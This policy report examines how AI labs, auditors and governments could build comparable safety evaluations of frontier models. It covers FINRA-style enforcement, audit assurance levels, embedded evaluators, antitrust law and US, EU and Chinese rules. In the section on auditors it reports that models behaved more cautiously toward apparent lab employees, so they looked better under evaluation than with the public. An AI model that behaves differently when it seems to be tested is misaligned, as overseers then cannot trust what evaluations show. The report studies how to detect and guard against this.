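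Competitors also have less reason to police each other's results in safety tests than in speed tests. Companies in a speed test compete for rank, so each gains by exposing a rival's trick. Labs in a safety test all want to pass, and a lab that complains about a rival's weak elicitation may have to spend more on its own. Some labs would still object, especially if they had already paid for expensive safeguards that a rival had avoided, but a consortium could not rely on such objections.

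### What FINRA can do to a broker

FINRA, the model for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, has powers that none of these consortia have. It writes rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, examines their records and tests the people who want to work for them. When FINRA investigates, firms have to hand over documents and make staff available for questioning. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, FINRA's largest fine ever, and also ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

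Expulsion is the most serious of these penalties because the law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. A firm that loses its membership usually has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a computer maker expelled from SPEC could still sell computers.

The SEC, the government regulator that oversees FINRA, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. It also inspects FINRA and hears firms' appeals against FINRA's penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court thought a private body probably could not lawfully put a firm out of business on its own authority.

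With voluntary standards and no government supervisor, the Standards Authority could copy FINRA's rulebook, examinations and qualifications for staff, but an expelled lab could keep selling its models. FINRA's investigations can also take years, and by then a lab would have replaced the model under investigation.

### What an independent audit requires

An auditor could examine a lab more closely than competitors can, and would not need a government's powers if the lab cooperated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors check a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry standards. The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. It would include models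 that the company uses only internally.

Brundage and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. Level 2 requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4.

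An audit at the levels available today therefore can't rule out a determined lie, but it can catch mistakes, poor elicitation and claims that don't match the company's records. These problems are probably more common.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets terms for a closer arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside a lab. More than 100 people signed this open letter, published on 18 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators. The signatories set five conditions:

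- Evaluators must be independent. A lab cannot own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on their findings.
- Each lab should have several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and they should be free to disagree in public.
- Evaluators must be able to publish their methods and findings and to speak directly to the company's board.
- They need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding.
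- Their access should match that of the company's own senior risk staff.

The letter also recommends AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for such evaluations, and cites its early use by the evaluation organisations METR, Transluce and SecureBio. AEF-1 governs the relationship between a lab and its evaluator. It could complement a common test, since two evaluators with excellent access might still produce scores that readers can't compare.

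Many of the people behind the paper and the letter belong to organisations that might get more work if labs accepted these ideas. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and the letter's signatories include the heads of several evaluation organisations. But the letter's conditions would limit what evaluators could earn from labs, and signatories such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell do not run evaluation companies.

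### Access, payment and speed

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed on 12 September that outside evaluators work inside the leading labs to check that a slowdown in AI development was real. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and could publish their findings. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko collected objections from people who know auditing well.

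Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that documents alone are of little use, and that an auditor who receives a million of them can do no more than one who receives none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he told Krywko. Brundage and his colleagues recommend access that includes staff interviews, and the Forum asks in its letter for candid one-to-one conversations with the relevant staff, so the proposals already meet this objection.

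Auditors who work closely with a lab may also become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, warned of this. Brundage and his colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between labs and auditors. Having several evaluation organisations, as the letter demands, would make it harder for a lab to win them all over. A consortium could also rotate the auditors, although each new team would need time to learn how the lab works.

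Amodei would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the findings, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Edwards replied that redaction would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The letter allows some redaction, for a limited time and for a short list of reasons, but does not specify who would settle a dispute. If the lab decides, it can describe an embarrassing weakness as a security secret. An arbitrator who could read the full report would be safer, but the lab would have to agree in advance to accept the arbitrator's decision.

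Payment raises similar difficulties. The letter forbids payment that depends on the findings but would allow a lab to pay a fixed fee. Even then, an auditor that gets most of its income from one lab knows which findings the lab would prefer, and may worry about the next contract. Brundage and his colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that labs can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay. Labs could instead pay a levy into a common fund and let the steward assign the auditors. Auditors would then no longer depend on any one lab for work, but the labs as a group would still fund them.

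Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and his colleagues acknowledge that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes its model or the software around it. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically if any of them stops being true. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management at regular intervals, start a new review after a major release or accident, and use software to watch for smaller changes in between.

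This would need a lot of skilled people. As an example with invented figures, suppose an audit takes ten specialists six weeks, and five labs each have four major releases a year. The 20 audits would take 1,200 weeks of work, or about 26 people working 46 weeks a year. If each release needed three separate teams, it would take 78 people. Chiodo's standard would require many more, because he thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Auditors would have to recruit these people from the same small group that the labs want to hire.

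The models' own behaviour may also mislead auditors. In August 2026 Transluce reported that leading models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be, even when the tasks were the same. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI labs, so an evaluator who works inside a lab could see better behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but newer ones don't, which makes the problem harder to detect.

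Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when nothing in its input suggests a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that random samples of ordinary conversations would be enough, because they can't reveal a new problem before it happens. Auditors probably need both tests and samples of ordinary use, since the samples could at least show whether a model behaves better in tests than it does with customers.

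### What a consortium could check alone

A consortium could run most routine checks under a contract with its members. It would need outside help when a lab refused to cooperate or had never joined.

| Check | What the consortium could do alone | What it would need from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harness count correctly? | Run a dummy model with known answers | Nothing |
| Do the logs support the score? | Re-score a random sample | A way to find runs that the lab left out |
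| Can others repeat the result? | Repeat tests on released models | A right to test unreleased models if the lab refuses |
| Is the auditor independent? | Certify auditors and assign them to labs | Legal protection against retaliation |
| Do non-members follow the rules? | Test models that the public can use | A law, or pressure from large customers |

Checking logs would take little work. If a lab had altered one log in ten and the steward's staff re-scored 20 at random, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one altered log (1 − 0.9²⁰). To find a test that the lab ran but never reported, the staff would need the lab's own computing records, which a lab with something to hide might withhold.

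The consortium could certify auditors at first, but another body should later take over, because the labs control the consortium and would in effect be choosing their own inspectors. Brundage and his colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit that inspects the accountants of American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

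Penalties are the hardest part for a consortium to supply. In the evaluation game described earlier, a lab kept using the common test only if it would lose more than it gained by leaving. If the steward catches only some violations, the penalty has to be larger. Suppose a lab gains $200 million by hiding a bad result and releasing a model early, and has a one in four chance of being caught. The penalty must then exceed $800 million for hiding the result to lose money on average. FINRA's record fine would be far too small, and the TPC's $10,000 would be negligible.

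A warning on a published result, like those SPEC used, would cost a lab much more if governments and large companies refused to buy models that carried one. Brundage and his colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems and ask for insurance against AI risks. These measures would put pressure on labs that want such customers. If a lab uses its most dangerous model only internally, it has no sales of that model to lose, so only a government could compel it to accept an inspection or stop using the model. The government could leave the writing of the tests to others. American law, for example, requires brokers to join FINRA and leaves much of the detailed work of regulating them to that organization.

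## Competition law and government standards

When AI labs agree to use a common test, they are competitors making an agreement, so Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 applies. It forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Workstation makers cooperated on X under the same law, and AI labs could probably set testing standards in much the same way. An agreement to slow down or hold back models carries far more legal risk. In September 2026, some customers sued four of the labs, alleging that they had made such an agreement.

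### What the law protects

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, meaning that a plaintiff does not have to prove harm to competition. They judge the rest under the *rule of reason*, by examining the market and the agreement's actual effects. Technical standards usually fall under the rule of reason because they can increase competition. X, for example, let a customer run the same program on Sun and DEC workstations.

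Companies that lose an antitrust suit normally pay *treble damages*, or three times the harm. If an illegal agreement cost ten million subscribers $20 each, the harm would be $200 million, and the companies would owe $600 million plus the subscribers' legal fees.

Congress worried that this risk would deter useful cooperation. It protected joint research in 1984 and joint production in 1993, when it renamed the law the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). In 2004, a third act extended the protection to organisations that develop standards.

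The three acts give joint ventures and standards bodies some protection under antitrust law but exempt nobody from it. The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* explains that courts must use the rule of reason for the ventures and bodies that the acts cover, and that these may recover their legal fees if they win. Both protections are automatic. A venture or standards body can also limit its damages to the actual harm, $200 million in the example, but only if it notifies the department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days. The department then publishes a notice.

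X Consortium, Inc., which succeeded the MIT consortium, first filed under the 1993 act on 15 September 1993, before it took over from MIT, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1994). It filed again as organisations joined or left. The department's notice of June 1994, *National Cooperative Research X Consortium, Inc.; Notification*, lists about three dozen new members, including the XFree86 Project. The company was still filing in May 1996, a month before it announced that it would hand over X. Its notices mention no earlier filing by the MIT consortium, which might have qualified under the 1984 act.

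The notices call the consortium a "group research project", and this classification affects who could owe treble damages if a court found that a standard broke the law. The U.S. Code protects every participant in a joint venture, but in a standards body it protects the organisation and not the companies that take part and stand to benefit from the standard.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore be safer if they organised their planned Standards Authority as a research venture. The law's definition of research includes testing engineering techniques and exchanging research information, so work on a shared harness might well qualify, though certifying auditors year after year looks less like research.

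To qualify as a standards body, the Authority would need open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Congress said in 2004 that these requirements include letting everyone affected participate and giving them ready access to essential information about the standard. The labs reportedly plan to leave out Meta and many open-model developers at first, which would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. Keeping test items secret could also conflict with the requirement for access to information, though the Authority might publish its procedure as the standard and have a separate organisation hold the items.

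### The dispute over antivirus tests

A lawsuit over tests of security software raised many of the same questions. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) includes companies that sell antivirus products and companies that test them, but the sellers can outvote the testers. In May 2018, AMTSO adopted a standard that required testers to show sellers their test plans in advance. NSS Labs, a member that tested products, refused to follow the standard, arguing that sellers could use the plans to prepare their products for the test, much as an AI lab could if it saw the test items early. It sued AMTSO and several sellers, alleging that the sellers had agreed to boycott any tester that ignored the standard.

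The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit in August 2019 but allowed NSS Labs to amend its complaint. The *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend* lists several weaknesses in the complaint. The standard was voluntary, AMTSO's members had adopted it in what looked like a legitimate vote, and it had the plausible purpose of making testing fairer. NSS Labs had also failed to define the market or show how much power the sellers had in it. ESET, one of the companies it sued, had voted against the standard.

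AMTSO argued that the 2004 act protected it, but the Department of Justice said the court could not assume this. The department's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) pointed out that a rule requiring 70 per cent of the votes does not prove consensus if one group holds most of them. For example, if three AI labs and one testing organisation each had a vote, the labs would have 75 per cent and could pass a standard that the tester opposed. The judge left the question open, and NSS Labs dropped the case that December, according to Wilson Sonsini (2019), the law firm that defended Symantec.

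The case is encouraging for labs, but it also shows that stricter standards carry more legal risk. The judge gave weight to the fact that AMTSO's standard was voluntary, and the standard did not prescribe a test method. An AI standard would need a detailed method to make results comparable. Enforcement would also raise the legal risk. If the labs agreed to hire only auditors approved by their own Authority, a rejected auditor could accuse them of a boycott. Open criteria and a right of appeal would make that accusation harder to prove.

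### Agreeing to test and agreeing to wait

If several labs agree to give each model ten attempts at every item and to publish the scores, each lab still decides for itself when to release a model and what to charge. Customers also learn more about the products, which should help competition.

If the labs also agreed not to release any model that scores above 50 per cent, a court could see this as a limit on output, because they would be withholding products from customers. The NCRPA would probably not help them. It protects agreements that restrict what a participant does outside the venture only if the venture reasonably requires the restriction, and a lab can write a test without delaying its next model.

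A good motive would not necessarily make the second agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had agreed not to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, and that the engineers could not defend their agreement by arguing that competition was unsafe.

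Labs can reduce the risk by leaving the threshold to each developer, which matches X's split between mechanism and policy. They would also need to be careful about what information they share. A shared log of past test results is fairly safe, but if labs told each other the scores and release dates of their next models, they could coordinate delays without any formal agreement. An independent steward could collect each lab's unreleased results and keep them from the others.

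### The waiver and the lawsuit

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted labs to coordinate on the pace of development. He wrote that it would help if the American government mediated or at least enabled their discussions, and that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he did not think the labs had to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin the work.

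On 18 September, four subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They want to represent other paying customers across the country. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the companies made subscriptions less valuable by agreeing to slow development. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption.

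The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* rely on executives' public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's reply shows they went ahead anyway. They also cite a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This work seems to have been on the standards body, so even legitimate cooperation on testing could become evidence in a case about delay.

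Publicly supporting an idea is different from agreeing to carry it out. In the NSS Labs case, the same district court required facts that plausibly suggested a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". The plaintiffs will have to show that the four companies made such a commitment, and the companies can answer that each was stating its own view. Labs that want a common test would still be wise to keep that work, and the people doing it, separate from any talks about pace.

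Amodei's waiver has found little support in Washington. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a more modest proposal, a bill to let labs share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

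The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in November whether labs that coordinate a slowdown for safety need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes their answers anonymously. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that agencies should weigh safety against lost competition at all. A third thought a standards body could deal with safety concerns under existing law.

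Several experts suggested a *business review letter*, in which the Department of Justice states whether it intends to challenge a plan a company has described. A letter about common tests would be useful, but it would not stop private plaintiffs like those in the *Buist* case from suing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

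An American waiver would not exempt labs from European competition law, which also applies to foreign companies' agreements that affect the European market. Since 2004, companies have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that labs seeking a waiver in Europe have "nobody to ask".

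### The White House accord

Labs would have less need to agree among themselves if a government told them how to test. In 2004 Congress noted that plaintiffs generally cannot use antitrust law to challenge standards that a government has written. The developers of X never had to deal with a government that wrote its own rules for window systems, but AI labs already face several sets of rules.

The White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration would rather work with the companies than regulate them. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord, which contained four commitments but no dates.

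In early December, after meeting the administration's AI task force, the companies accepted a set of deadlines. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

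The published commitments do not name a test or a method. Each company chooses its auditor and writes its own internal standards, so the accord could produce six audits that nobody can compare. The Standards Authority plans to set qualifications for auditors, but it may not open until after the companies have hired theirs.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators or a particular test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government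 bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar rules.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires an independent audit every year. Two new California laws deal with auditors. SB 813 has a state agency bring together working groups to set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from carrying out AI audits. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors. The Transparency Coalition, which describes these measures in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, helped to shape some of them.

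A federal law could replace these state rules with a single set. Proposals in Congress include the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills. Any such law would produce comparable results only if it both required testing and specified the method.

### The European Union's code and technical standards

The European Union has gone further in regulating how models are evaluated. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act does not contain those protocols, but a code of practice published in July 2025 partly fills this gap until European standards bodies write a technical standard.

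Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to test models rigorously, with enough elicitation to show what a model can really do. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. The code does not fix the test items, the harness or the token budget, so two labs could follow it and produce scores that readers can't compare. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

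Developers must meet the Act's requirements whether or not they sign. The European Commission can test models itself, appoint experts to do so and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. That exceeds the $800 million penalty needed in the earlier example of a lab that hides a bad result. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million for each violation.

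A formal European standard may take a long time. The standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline for standards on another part of the EU AI Act, the rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring.

| Rules | Who tests | By what method | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company's own team monitors safety; an auditor it hires reviews | Each company chooses | None |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, with outside evaluators if it wishes | The developer chooses and publishes its approach | Up to $1 million per violation |
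| EU AI Act and code | The developer and usually outside evaluators; the Commission may also test | General rules for good tests, but no common items or harness | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Developers beyond the consortium's reach

An American consortium cannot make a foreign lab join. Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, publish the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer's help.

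Downloadable models are easier to test in one respect, because a steward can run its secret test items on a copy without the developer's cooperation. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek models in 2025. But outsiders can't download a model until it is available to everyone. If a test then shows that the model can help with a serious cyberattack, nobody can recall the copies, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Only the developer can run a test early enough to prevent this.

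An agreement among American labs to withhold a dangerous capability would delay its spread, but perhaps not for long. If Chinese open models were eight months behind, the capability might be freely available eight months later. Companies and governments could use those months to fix their software, for example, and a common test would help them know what to prepare for.

In 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published security requirements for generative AI services that are much more specific than the American or European rules. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw a sample of at least 1,000, and show that at least 90 per cent of the model's answers are acceptable. The provider can run the test itself or hire someone else to do it. The questions cover political content, discrimination and other risks to users, so the results give little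 indication of whether a model could help to build a weapon.

Some Chinese companies have shown interest in common safety tests. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax contributed to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference in China. It recommends coordinating safety evaluations across countries so that the evidence is comparable, and improving joint arrangements for open models. Its review of 24 countries found that most were weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. The report does not commit any of these companies to a test, and it does not list DeepSeek or Moonshot among its contributors.

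The X Consortium had members in Japan, Korea and France, and it could admit them because none of the material it shared was dangerous. American labs are unlikely to show Chinese competitors a set of biological weapons tasks, but they could still publish the procedure, the harness and the log format. A Chinese lab could use these with its own tasks, without joining an American body or accepting its authority over releases.

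### A common test in law

A law requiring every developer to take the same test could create the penalty for leaving that is needed in the evaluation game. It would also cover companies that refuse to join the consortium. It would remove much of the antitrust risk, because the labs would not need an agreement with each other.

Governments can use a test that a consortium has written. In 1990 the American government adopted the X protocol and libraries as a federal purchasing standard, FIPS 158, instead of designing its own window system. Congress found in 2004 that private standards had replaced thousands of government ones. California or the European Commission could likewise accept results from a consortium's test as evidence that a developer had met its legal duties.

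Government standards could also diverge, and they have already begun to in small ways. The European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, while California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would probably face the European requirements but not California's. An auditor might soon need a place on California's register, a licence in Virginia and a certificate from the Standards Authority, each with different conditions. If these governments also set their own token budgets and rules for failed runs, a lab would have to repeat its most expensive tests for each of them.

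For now, most of the disagreement is about who must report and who may audit. The American and European rules leave the details of testing largely open, so they do not yet prevent labs from using one procedure everywhere. That gives a consortium a chance to offer a common method before governments write incompatible ones.

A binding test could also become obsolete. FIPS 158 referred to Release 3 of X11, and MIT had reached Release 4 by November that year. This did little harm because the core protocol had not changed, but an old AI test may be saturated or in every model's training data. When an American agency writes a private standard into a regulation, it must specify an edition, and later editions have no legal force until the agency amends the regulation. Congress noted in 2004 that standards bodies typically reaffirm or revise their standards every three to five years, but an AI test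 can become obsolete in less than one.

The law could avoid some of this delay by specifying only the parts of an evaluation that last. It could require developers to test before release, keep complete logs in a common format and give regulators access to them. A steward under government supervision, like FINRA, could then replace test items and adjust the token budgets. The supervisor would have to approve changes within weeks, and it would need enough technical staff to notice if the labs were making the test easier.

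Agreement between countries would be harder, since no government wants to depend on a test that another controls. The government institutes that have tested models together could start by agreeing on a procedure and checking whether their results match on the same model. Each could then use its own secret test items and still accept another institute's result, which would spare labs some repeated tests.
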